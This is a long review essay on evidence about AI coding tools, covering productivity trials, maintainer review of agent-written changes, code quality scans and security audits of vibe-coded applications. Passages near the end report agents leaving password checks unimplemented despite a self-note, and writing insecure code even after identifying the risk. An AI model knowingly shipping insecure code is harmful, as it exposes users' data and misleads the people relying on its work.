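Developers usually blame a lack of time. Ramač, Mandić and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt*, surveyed 653 practitioners in six countries about technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make software more expensive to change later. They cited deadlines most often as the cause. About 20% of the practitioners' examples involved testing, such as planned tests that were never run, compared with 22% that involved poor design, the largest group. Late delivery was one of the three most cited effects, so shortcuts taken to meet one deadline seem to have made later ones harder to meet. People have an obvious reason to blame deadlines rather than themselves for their shortcuts, but other kinds of research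 also find that time matters.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. Checking was one of the first things developers cut. In one survey of 226 people, time pressure was the most commonly named obstacle to review, cited by 75%. In interviews for another study, developers said that under pressure they tested less and largely stopped tidying their code.

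In a study covered by the review, Cataldo measured time pressure in distributed projects by the number of simultaneous tasks and found that it was the most important source of errors. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the expected number of defects by 47%. This result is especially relevant to people who run several coding agents. Hale and colleagues, however, found no significant increase in defects on projects with shortened schedules.

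Deadlines can also lead people to take shortcuts they know are bad. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts a case from Robert Austin of Harvard Business School. A team installing software in a new factory fell behind. The developers knew failures would be expensive, but they took a shortcut they expected to crash the system later, when their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline. A few months later the software failed as they had expected, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

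Austin's *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* models developers who care about quality but may take shortcuts because they fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. Surprisingly, the model implies that managers may get fewer shortcuts by setting unrealistic deadlines more often, because a developer who misses one would then be one of many.

Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, tested this with students who played in pairs for money. A player with an unrealistic deadline could report a delay or take a hidden shortcut. A player who reported a delay lost 4 points if the other player appeared to be on schedule. If one player took a shortcut, both lost 2 points, and if both did, each lost 3. With an honest partner, you lose 2 points for certain if you take a shortcut, but if you report a delay, you lose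 4 points only when your partner has a realistic deadline. Honesty is therefore the better choice with an honest partner when at least half of the deadlines are unrealistic.

When 40% of deadlines were unrealistic, players who faced one took the shortcut 75% of the time. When 90% were unrealistic, they took it 21% of the time. In a second experiment, in which students wrote real web pages, the difference was smaller, at 58% and 40%. These were students playing for small sums, and Basten and colleagues concede that setting so many impossible deadlines might be unworkable in practice. But the penalty for poor quality was the same in every version of the game, and players still took fewer shortcuts when a delay was less likely to make them look bad.

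### Does internal quality pay for itself?

Fowler's argument in *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* makes it harder to explain why so many developers took shortcuts. Fowler imagines two programmers selling flight-delay apps that look and work the same. One app has tidy code and costs $10, while the other has messy code and costs $6. At first, customers have no reason to pay the extra $4. But over the next few months, the first programmer adds a feature every week while the second struggles to add any, and customers switch to the first app. On this view, skimping on internal quality loses money, so even developers who care only about money have a reason not to do it.

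How soon they start to lose matters. Fowler asked skilled developers, who told him that poor code slows them down significantly "within a few weeks". He admits that this is opinion, because nobody knows how to measure a software team's output. In a 2024 note he adds a study by Adam Tornhill and Markus Borg of 39 companies' codebases, in which low-quality code had 15 times the defect density and its problems took more than twice as long to resolve. However, Tornhill and Borg graded the code with their own proprietary tool, and a difficult problem can produce both messy code and many defects.

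If Fowler is right, even selfish developers should keep their code tidy, because it makes next month's work easier. But plenty of people think most software was bad long before AI. Beautiful Site's *Most Software Was Already Slop* argues that software written by humans was poor on average, especially at big companies, and that customers want the result and do not care about the craft. In *Slopcode Civilization*, apxhard blames the leaders who paid for software and told engineers to just get it done, and thinks AI has only sped up an existing trend. Neither essay offers data, though the surveys and monitoring studies suggest the same thing.

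These views can both be true if the savings from tidy code go to someone other than the developer who tidied it. Tidy code helps whoever changes it next, and a developer about to move to another project won't benefit. People may also misjudge what good code is worth. Fowler complains that when developers defend it as a matter of professionalism, managers come to see it as an expense. He also limits his argument to internal quality and accepts that better external quality, such as a carefully designed user interface, usually costs more. Cleaner code might make the double charge easier to find, but someone still has to want to look for it.

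A Beautiful Site argues that most industries will accept AI-written software that is only as good as the mediocre code it replaces. If the essay is right that past code was mediocre, AI tools have a low standard to beat, and people who use software made by careless developers could benefit even from code that a careful engineer would be ashamed of.

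## What randomised trials found about speed and quality

If careless people wrote such mediocre code by hand, researchers should be able to measure whether AI tools have improved on it. In a randomised trial, chance decides which developers get the tool, or which tasks they can use it for. Without randomisation, comparing developers who use the tools with those who do not would be misleading, because the two groups may also differ in skill, in the work they do and in how much they care. Researchers have run quite a few of these trials, but mostly to measure speed, and in several they recorded almost nothing about quality.

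### From 56% faster to 19% slower

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, report what they believed was the first randomised trial of an AI tool in professional software development. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers to write a small web server as quickly as possible, and gave GitHub Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. In each group, 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, so Copilot cut the time by 55.8%. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft.

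The task was very different from ordinary software work. The server only had to read a request and produce the right reply, without handling real network traffic. The programmers could see but not alter the twelve automatic tests, and they finished when their code first passed all twelve. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, the result of this single short exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the works the review covers.

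Trials inside companies found smaller gains. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises several. In the largest, which covered 4,867 developers and lasted between two and eight months, Cui and colleagues gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week, and junior developers gained the most, though *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) points out that the results varied clearly between the experiments. At Google, 96 developers worked on one realistic task, and those with AI features finished 21% faster on average. That difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the developers' proficiency and familiarity with the task.

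*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, objected that a count of tasks can rise without anyone getting more done. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, for example, and a developer can split the same work into more of them. To avoid this, Becker and colleagues had 16 developers list a total of 246 real tasks from the large open-source projects they regularly worked on, and only then decided by simulated coin flip whether AI was allowed on each one. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent.

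The developers did not notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Peng's freelancers underestimated their gain, putting it at 35% when the measured gain was 55.8%. Survey estimates of how much time AI saves people could therefore be too high or too low.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI seemed to slow them most on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and developers complained that the AI edited the wrong places and did not account for the projects' unwritten rules. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and did it by hand. Much of this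 would not apply to a small new project, where Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with a large speedup.

### METR's second trial

In August 2025 METR started another trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported the results in February. The trial included ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, and the data covered more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Tools | Effect of AI (95% interval) | What it recorded about quality |
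|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | Copilot, 2022 | 55.8% less time (21% to 89% less) | Whether code passed 12 tests |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 at three companies | Copilot | 26% more tasks a week | Whether code built successfully |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 in open source | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) | Time spent on corrections after review |
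| METR, returning developers | 10 in open source | Newer tools, including agents | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) | Developers' remarks |
| METR, new developers | 47 in open source | Newer tools, including agents | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) | Developers' remarks |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no gain. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

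METR does not trust its own figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI shortens five of them to nine hours and the other five to one hour. AI would halve the total, from 100 hours to 50. If the developer submitted only the first five tasks to the trial, the measured saving would be 10%.

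METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while they waited for an agent and struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. It believes that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

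METR (2026) next surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gap may arise because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project doesn't really need.

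METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know how wrong the first trial's participants were, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

### What the speed trials recorded about quality

Peng and colleagues say they did not examine code quality. Programmers with Copilot were 7 percentage points more likely to complete the task, but the confidence interval runs from 11 points less likely to 25 points more likely. Peng and colleagues mention that the tool could improve quality by suggesting better code than the programmer would have written, or reduce it if the programmer pays less attention. The trial did not measure either effect, which correspond to the default quality and the hours of checking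 in the model above.

Cui and colleagues recorded only how often builds succeeded, meaning that the automatic process for turning code into a running program finished without errors. Borg and colleagues report that builds succeeded less often with Copilot at Accenture, but that there was no difference across the three companies combined. Build success is a very weak test of quality, since a payment page that charges customers twice can still build without errors.

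In METR's first trial, the participants probably kept quality fairly constant. All of them said they submitted only high-quality pull requests, and three-quarters said they read every line that AI wrote. Another developer typically reviewed their work. After review, participants spent 15 minutes on corrections if they could use AI for the task and 9 minutes if they could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

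Like the careful developer in the model, these developers seem to have lost time to the AI's mistakes instead of letting them reach users. A careless developer with the same tool might have finished much sooner and passed the mistakes on. The 19% slowdown may therefore partly reflect how much these developers cared about quality.

Quality seems to have varied more in the second trial. Some developers told METR that their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in code quality or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. METR does not report which way the differences went. The time figures understate the benefit of AI if developers wrote more tests because an agent made it easy, and overstate it if they left out documentation they would otherwise have written.

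One company trial did find better code. At ANZ Bank, roughly 100 participants solved algorithmic exercises in Python over six weeks. Those using Copilot finished 42.3% faster, and the researchers reported that their code had fewer bugs and fewer signs of poor structure. Borg and colleagues note that the paper leaves out some details of the method. Exercises like these also test whether people can solve a problem already defined for them, which is only part of what makes software good.

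### Can other people change the code?

Borg and colleagues ran a trial on internal quality, testing whether developers find it harder to change code that someone else wrote with AI. In late 2024 they asked volunteers, nearly all of them professionals, to add a feature to a recipe website written in Java. Some used AI tools, most often Copilot and ChatGPT, and others used none. Then 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

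| Measure | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend the code | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 37 minutes less (90 less to 38 more) |
| Average CodeHealth score, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.05 higher (0.03 lower to 0.12 higher) |
| Median share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% | None (1 point lower to 1 point higher) |

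CodeHealth, a product of CodeScene, where Borg works, is a score that falls when code contains structures that are hard to follow. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect modest effects reliably. The interval for time runs from a saving of an hour and a half to a loss of more than half an hour.

Borg and colleagues also did not randomly assign AI use in the first stage. They let people work the way they preferred, and the group that used AI contained slightly more Java beginners. So the trial compared two somewhat different sets of developers as well as two ways of working. It is still evidence against the idea that code written with AI is usually hard for the next person to work with, at least when professionals wrote it with the tools of 2024.

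One Java beginner had the AI do as much as it could and submitted 10,788 new lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large styling library. The solution had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first stage. If an unskilled person can get such a score mostly from the tool, the tool's default quality is good by this measure, but someone would still have to maintain over ten thousand lines, when the typical solution added fewer than 200. Advanced Java developers' code had test coverage about 10 percentage points lower than beginners' code.

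There is less evidence from trials about coding agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a browser-based variant of noughts and crosses. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But they did much worse on questions about their own code, and when everyone had to extend their game without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot group. This fits Naur's account, since the agent had given them a program without the theory behind it.

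Students who put more effort into review seemed to understand more. Those who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by typing their next request. However, these groups had only seven and six students, and those who reviewed each file had also scored higher on an earlier web programming quiz, so the difference may reflect skill as much as care. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is far behind the models available in late 2026. A newer agent would probably build a better game, but its users might not understand the code any better.

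### 187 ways to measure the effect

These results are hard to combine because the studies rarely measure the same thing. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants, more of them surveys than experiments. They found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and the median paper used six. Even the time to complete a task might be measured directly in one paper, estimated by developers as a percentage saved in another, and rated on a five-point scale in a third.

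Of the results on productivity, 63% were positive, 10% negative and 23% neutral, with the rest mixed. Results based on developers' perceptions were positive 71% of the time, compared with 55% for objective measures. Some questionnaires can hardly record a bad result, because a person who disagrees that AI improves their productivity may have noticed either no change or a loss.

Only 3 of the 16 results on code quality were negative, and many were neutral, so the review gives little support to the view that AI assistants generally damage code. But Wittig and colleagues counted only the direction of each result, so a small improvement in readability and a large rise in bugs would count equally. Their "code quality" category also mixes bug counts with test coverage and developers' opinions of how readable the code is.

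They also listed the factors that researchers thought might have influenced their results. Programming experience came up most often, in six papers, followed by experience with AI tools and task complexity. The six most common factors do not include how much the developers cared about the result.

### Why volunteers reveal little about careless developers

That omission matters because these trials probably included few careless developers. Borg and colleagues recruited people through social media and personal contacts, and offered them a signed copy of a book by one of the researchers. Of the 449 people who signed up, the analysis included only the 151 who submitted a solution that passed the required tests. One participant got the required test to pass in two to four hours and then spent another eight to twelve improving the code, without knowing whether anybody expected it.

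How people are paid in a trial can also change how much they check their work. METR paid its developers by the hour, so an extra hour of checking earned them money. In the first trial, they also usually recorded their screens. Even somebody who does not normally care about quality might have worked carefully under those conditions. The developers also chose their tasks before the tasks were randomised, so the trial could not show whether AI leads people to build things not worth building.

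Peng and colleagues came closer to the conditions of careless work, perhaps unintentionally. They paid for speed, nobody would ever use the servers, and programmers faced no penalty for faults that the twelve tests missed. The researchers could have sent the 70 finished servers requests that the tests did not cover, and compared hurried code written with Copilot to hurried code written by hand. That would have fairly tested whether the tool's default quality was better than what people produce when they have no reason to check their work.

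The trial by Balepur and colleagues comes closest to testing a coding agent on people with little reason to care about quality. The students received course credit for taking part, their games had no real users, and they did not see the 15-item checklist that the researchers used to mark the games. The agent raised their scores, and with its help students who knew little about web programming did about as well as those who knew a lot. This is some evidence that a coding agent can improve the work of people with little reason to care, at least when quality means following instructions. But the students had only 50 minutes, so part of the gain may have come from finishing in time. The checklist also covered only requirements that the students had been given, such as those about whose turn it was and when the game should end.

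## How good agent-written code is when nobody improves it

The students' checklist listed stated requirements, but users also depend on things that nobody asks for, such as a login page that rejects wrong passwords. A person who checks nothing gets whatever the tool does about these by default.

### Half of the code that passed its tests

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether AI-written code changes that pass automatic tests are good enough to use. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade attempts at 500 real problems from open-source projects. METR paid four maintainers, the people who decide what joins a project's main code, to review attempts at 95 of these problems as if they were ordinary pull requests. Two maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool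 pytest.

Maintainers judged 296 pull requests by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 by humans that the projects had already merged. They did not know which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed.

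The maintainers rejected some changes mainly because they did not solve the problem, some because they broke other code, and others because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons concern external quality. Users would never notice some of these failures, so the headline figure overstates how bad the software was for them. Claude Opus 4 won acceptance hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality.

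METR stresses that the study does not show a limit on what agents can do, because the models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. One attempt is still the right condition for measuring default quality, because someone who checks nothing gives no feedback. The human baseline is less suitable, because those changes had already been through review at well-run projects, and a careless developer's first draft would probably have done worse.

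All five models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR warns that newer ones may differ. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. When METR counted only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Test scores and merge rates since then

Newer models do far better on coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that in eight months the best models went from passing 23.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, to passing 80.3%. But OpenAI estimates about 30% of those tasks are broken. Many of the broken tasks have tests so strict that they reject correct work, which makes models look worse than they are. However, human reviewers thought the main problem in 9.4% of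 the tasks was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

The improvement is hard to see in people's ordinary work. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to the model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers among them. Access to the stronger model raised the share of their pull requests that they merged within a week by only 1.4 points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also found no gain from five other model upgrades.

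This is little evidence about quality, because hardly anyone was judging it. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Almost all pull requests were already being merged before the upgrades, so the merge rate had little room to rise. The same problem may affect *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which reports that merge rates for agents' pull requests rose over time in some kinds of work, such as user interfaces, and fell in others.

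Automatic checks are a better guide because they don't depend on the author's standards. After developers moved to a newer model, the share of pull requests with a failed check changed by 0.3 percentage points, which Hua could not distinguish from zero. Developers may have given the newer models harder work, and agents that run the tests first would fix many failures before opening a pull request. Still, these figures don't show that default quality has risen nearly as fast as benchmark scores.

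### More warnings, mostly because there was more code

Damage to internal quality can take months to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters made 55% more commits than expected in the first month and 14.5% more in the second, but the gain disappeared after that.

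The effects on the code lasted longer. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30%. SonarQube's measure of complexity, or how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Copied code did not increase significantly.

Much of this happened because the projects had more code. When He and colleagues controlled for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was about 9% higher. The checking model predicts this pattern when code becomes easier to produce and default quality stays the same.

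He et al. also estimate that a project whose complexity doubles adds about 65% fewer lines afterwards. Even so, complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the boost from Cursor, so they suspect that many developers became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. The data end in August 2025, when tools were much weaker than in late 2026, so the figures don't measure the effect of adopting an agent now.

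### Can an agent build on its own work?

Someone who never reads the code will usually ask an agent to make the next change too, so agents need to be able to work with code that agents wrote. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether they can.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took real tasks from four benchmarks and deleted the functions that each task would change. An agent rewrote those functions, and the researchers kept only the rewrites that passed the project's existing tests. The agent then attempted each task twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human original.

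In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code, with a largest drop of 13.1 points. Standard measures of tidiness, such as complexity, mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest signs were small differences in how the code validated input and handled errors, which can determine whether a customer who presses "pay" twice is charged twice.

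In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, make sequences of three small changes to the same project. Unlike Patel and colleagues, they left the agents' mistakes in the code for the next change. The agents never saw the tests.

| Code the agent inherited from itself | Share of later tasks | Everything worked afterwards, building on own code | Everything worked afterwards, building on developers' code |
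|---|---|---|---|
| Already failed earlier tests | 68% | 1.9% | 23.7% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 32% | 56.6% | 54.3% |

Agents did as well with their own earlier code as with code by the project's own developers, as long as the earlier code worked. If it didn't, they solved the new task less often and almost never repaired the earlier code. The best combination of agent and model completed all three changes without a failure in only 24% of the sequences.

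The two studies disagree about working code, since Patel and colleagues found harm where Pan and colleagues found none. The newer models may write better code, or bad code may matter less in the smaller tasks. Either way, Pan's results suggest that Naur was too pessimistic about programs that nobody understands. An agent can often change such a program successfully if the program already works, but a user who checks nothing can't know whether it does.

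*A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 papers published up to the end of 2024 and found both benefits and risks. The models in those papers are several generations old, so this earlier research is of little help here.

### Human and AI versions of the same function

The largest direct comparison is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo. They took 787,562 functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C, had AI models write each one again from its description, and scanned all the versions for likely faults.

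Most of the models were old. The OpenAI model used for Python and Java was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered early versions of ChatGPT. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. Human code had the problems of large, long-lived projects, such as tangled logic in Java, while AI code repeated simple mistakes, such as requesting information and never using it.

Security results depended on the language. In Java, 3.0% of the human functions had a security warning, compared with 6.1% to 19.6% of the AI models' functions. The gap was smaller in Python. In C, where programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, human code had more serious warnings than any of the models' code, mostly for buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved space can hold. All three models' code had more race conditions than the human code. In a race condition, the result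 depends on which of two actions finishes first, for example when a customer presses "pay" in two tabs.

Improta and colleagues then tried Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the most fault-prone tasks.

| Language | Functions with a defect warning (human / Claude) | With a security warning (human / Claude) | With a serious security warning (human / Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0% / 63.0% | 15.5% / 28.0% | 1.5% / 7.5% |
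| Java | 57.5% / 64.5% | 12.5% / 16.0% | 2.5% / 2.5% |
| C | 72.0% / 68.5% | 40.0% / 46.5% | 15.0% / 14.0% |

Claude's functions were 79% to 99% as long as the human ones, so the finding that AI writes stripped-down code is out of date. Claude's code had 933 defects and the human code had 947, of much the same kinds, so the idea that AI makes more and different ordinary mistakes is also out of date. Claude's code has caught up less on security, where the gap with human code is clear in Python, borderline in C and within the range of chance in Java.

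The comparison may be slightly unfair to Claude, because Improta and colleagues picked tasks on which at least two of the older models had made the same kind of mistake. The scanners also flag only suspicious patterns, some of which are harmless, and don't check whether a function does its job.

### Security flaws in vibe-coded applications

A whole application can be insecure in ways that no single function reveals. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Claude Code or Lovable, in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They audited 200 that were live on the public internet. AI agents searched for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), and two researchers had to confirm each one.

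Of the agent-written applications examined, 91% had at least one vulnerability. Two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities found were of high or critical severity. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, was exposing a large amount of customer information. In another, the agent had left itself a note to add password verification later and never did, so the login page accepted anyone who typed a registered email address.

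More than half of the vulnerabilities broke a rule that nobody had stated, such as the rule that the server must check whether a user is allowed to see the data they request. These faults don't show up in normal use. The owner of the site without passwords could have logged in every day without noticing a problem. Caring more would not have helped an owner who did not know what to look for, so the audit can't distinguish lack of care from lack of judgement.

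Deng and colleagues tested newer models by recreating the circumstances of 70 of the vulnerabilities and asking agents to build the same features, three times under each set of conditions.

| Model and request | Runs that brought the vulnerability back |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna (weakest), short request | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (middle), short request | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (strongest), short request | 26.2% |
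| Terra, asked for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Terra, given detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

A stronger model helped up to a point and then stopped helping. Deng and colleagues deliberately chose cases that had gone wrong, so the percentages don't show how often these models produce vulnerabilities in general. They also don't show how much agents have improved since building the original applications, because the same old model would have got some of these cases right on a second try.

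More surprisingly, the request more than halved the rate, though it added only a few words and took the user almost no effort. In the checking model, such an easy improvement could reach people who do not care much, but they would still have to think of asking unless the toolmakers did it for them. The detailed instructions made the code less secure, apparently because the agents followed them literally and left out precautions that the instructions did not mention. A user who knows enough to give technical instructions, but not good ones, may therefore get less secure code than a complete beginner.

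In about a fifth of the runs that went wrong, the agent identified the risk but wrote the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment in the code. A careful developer might act on the warning, but someone who reads neither the code nor the agent's messages will miss it.

### What the careless person would have had instead

None of these studies compared agent-written code with code that careless people wrote by hand, which is the comparison needed to test the claim about such people. The human code came from projects whose maintainers had often reviewed it, and the audit of vibe-coded applications included no human-written ones. Deng and colleagues do cite figures from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Broken access control, which lets people reach data or functions they should not, affected 64% of their applications and 3.7% of those in the OWASP data. But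 they warn against comparing the two directly because the scope and methods differed so much. An equally intensive search of small websites that people built by hand in a hurry might also have found many security flaws.

A professional developer who never tests would otherwise have written the code by hand. Code from Claude Opus 4.8 draws about as many defect warnings as code from established open-source projects, so it very likely contains fewer ordinary mistakes than this developer's own code would. It is less certain that its Python code would be more secure. Users might not encounter fewer faults overall, because the developer may now produce far more code.

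Developers in a hurry also used to copy code from websites and adjust it until it seemed to work. Using an agent instead is probably an improvement, because it can at least fit the code to the project and run it, but the studies here did not compare the two.

Before coding agents, a shop owner who could not program would probably have signed up for an established payment service, whose maker has thousands of customers to lose and so has good reason to check its work. If the owner now has an agent build a payment page from scratch, the shop's customers may well be worse off, even if the agent writes better code than most programmers. Brooks's payroll buyers at least got a standard package that many other firms had already tried.

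Sometimes the alternative to flawed code is no software at all. Only about 11% of the applications that Deng and colleagues collected had a working public address, and many of the rest may never have been used by anyone but their maker. An insecure tool that sorts one person's recipes is better than no tool. The healthcare platform is harder to defend, because its customers bore the risk of software that was convenient for the provider.

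## What happens when reviewers receive work its author has not checked

The owner of an insecure website can publish it without asking anyone, but on a shared project somebody else usually has to accept the work first. If the author of a pull request has not checked it, the reviewer can check it instead, and any faults may never reach users. The author's lack of care then takes up the reviewer's time, and its effect on quality depends on how much time reviewers have.

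Until recently, careless authors could leave only so much checking to reviewers. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) that writing a change usually took more time and effort than reviewing it, although review could seem slower because pull requests sat in queues.

Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. An author would need 32 hours to fill a reviewer's eight-hour day with untested changes. If an agent lets the author produce each change in five minutes, filling that day takes 40 minutes. The author probably doesn't want to waste the reviewer's day in either case, but slower writing limited how much of the reviewer's time the author could waste. In the checking model, the reviewer's lost day is part of the harm from unchecked work, and the author may count very little of it.

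Ronacher gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI project that had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. When requests arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog keeps growing. A project that receives 60 a day and can handle 50 will have 2,500 waiting after 250 days. By then, the code has changed, many of the older requests no longer fit it, and their authors may have lost interest. Ronacher concludes that such a project has to slow the arrival of requests or review them faster.

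Well-tested changes also take time to review, so a long queue does not prove carelessness. Ronacher says he was already the bottleneck two years earlier and will remain one as long as he has to answer for what he ships.

### What reviewers complain about

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) studies how developers discuss the problem online. In September 2025, the researchers searched Hacker News and three Reddit forums for the phrase "AI slop", which means low-quality content made with AI, and collected 1,154 posts. One of them drafted 40 labels for the themes in five of the discussions, and the team merged and revised these into 15. Claude Code then labelled all the posts, and one of the researchers checked every label by hand and changed 234.

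Many of the posts were about how little effort the code's author had made compared with the reviewer. One team of six reviewers was receiving 30 pull requests a day. Another reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Some reviewers complained that authors were using them to work out what was wrong with the AI's code and supply the next prompt. Simon Højberg, in an essay that Willison quotes, writes that reviewers have become "the first layer of quality control instead of one of the last".

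Some of these authors may have lacked the judgement to check their code, rather than simply being careless. One reviewer asked people whether they knew what their code did, and they did not. The most common theme, in 256 posts, was the pressures that lead people to produce slop, such as employers who want speed and public activity counts that make a busy GitHub account look impressive. Baltes and colleagues call the result a tragedy of the commons, because each author gains by submitting work quickly while the reviewers' attention, which everyone shares, runs out.

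People who use the phrase "AI slop" are usually annoyed already, so the posts show what problems reviewers have but not how common those problems are. The researchers also dropped one discussion because it was about using AI successfully.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for opinions on both the harms and benefits of AI for code review. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, removed those that were not really about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three AI coders labelled the sample and had to support each label with a quotation. One was neutral, one looked for harms, and one looked for benefits. The researchers used the resulting 4,838 labels to build, largely by hand, a map of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. They present the map as a theory to test, because it rests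 on public claims and some of the posts may be AI-written.

In this theory, generated code is hard to review partly because reviewers have no intention to check it against. Suppose an agent fixes the shop's double charge by ignoring any second payment within 30 seconds. A reviewer would want to know why the agent chose 30 seconds. Perhaps the bank needs that long to respond, or perhaps the agent made the number up, and customers who want to buy two gift cards in a row won't be able to. An author who never read the fix can't explain the choice, so the reviewer has to work out what the reasons were, if there were any.

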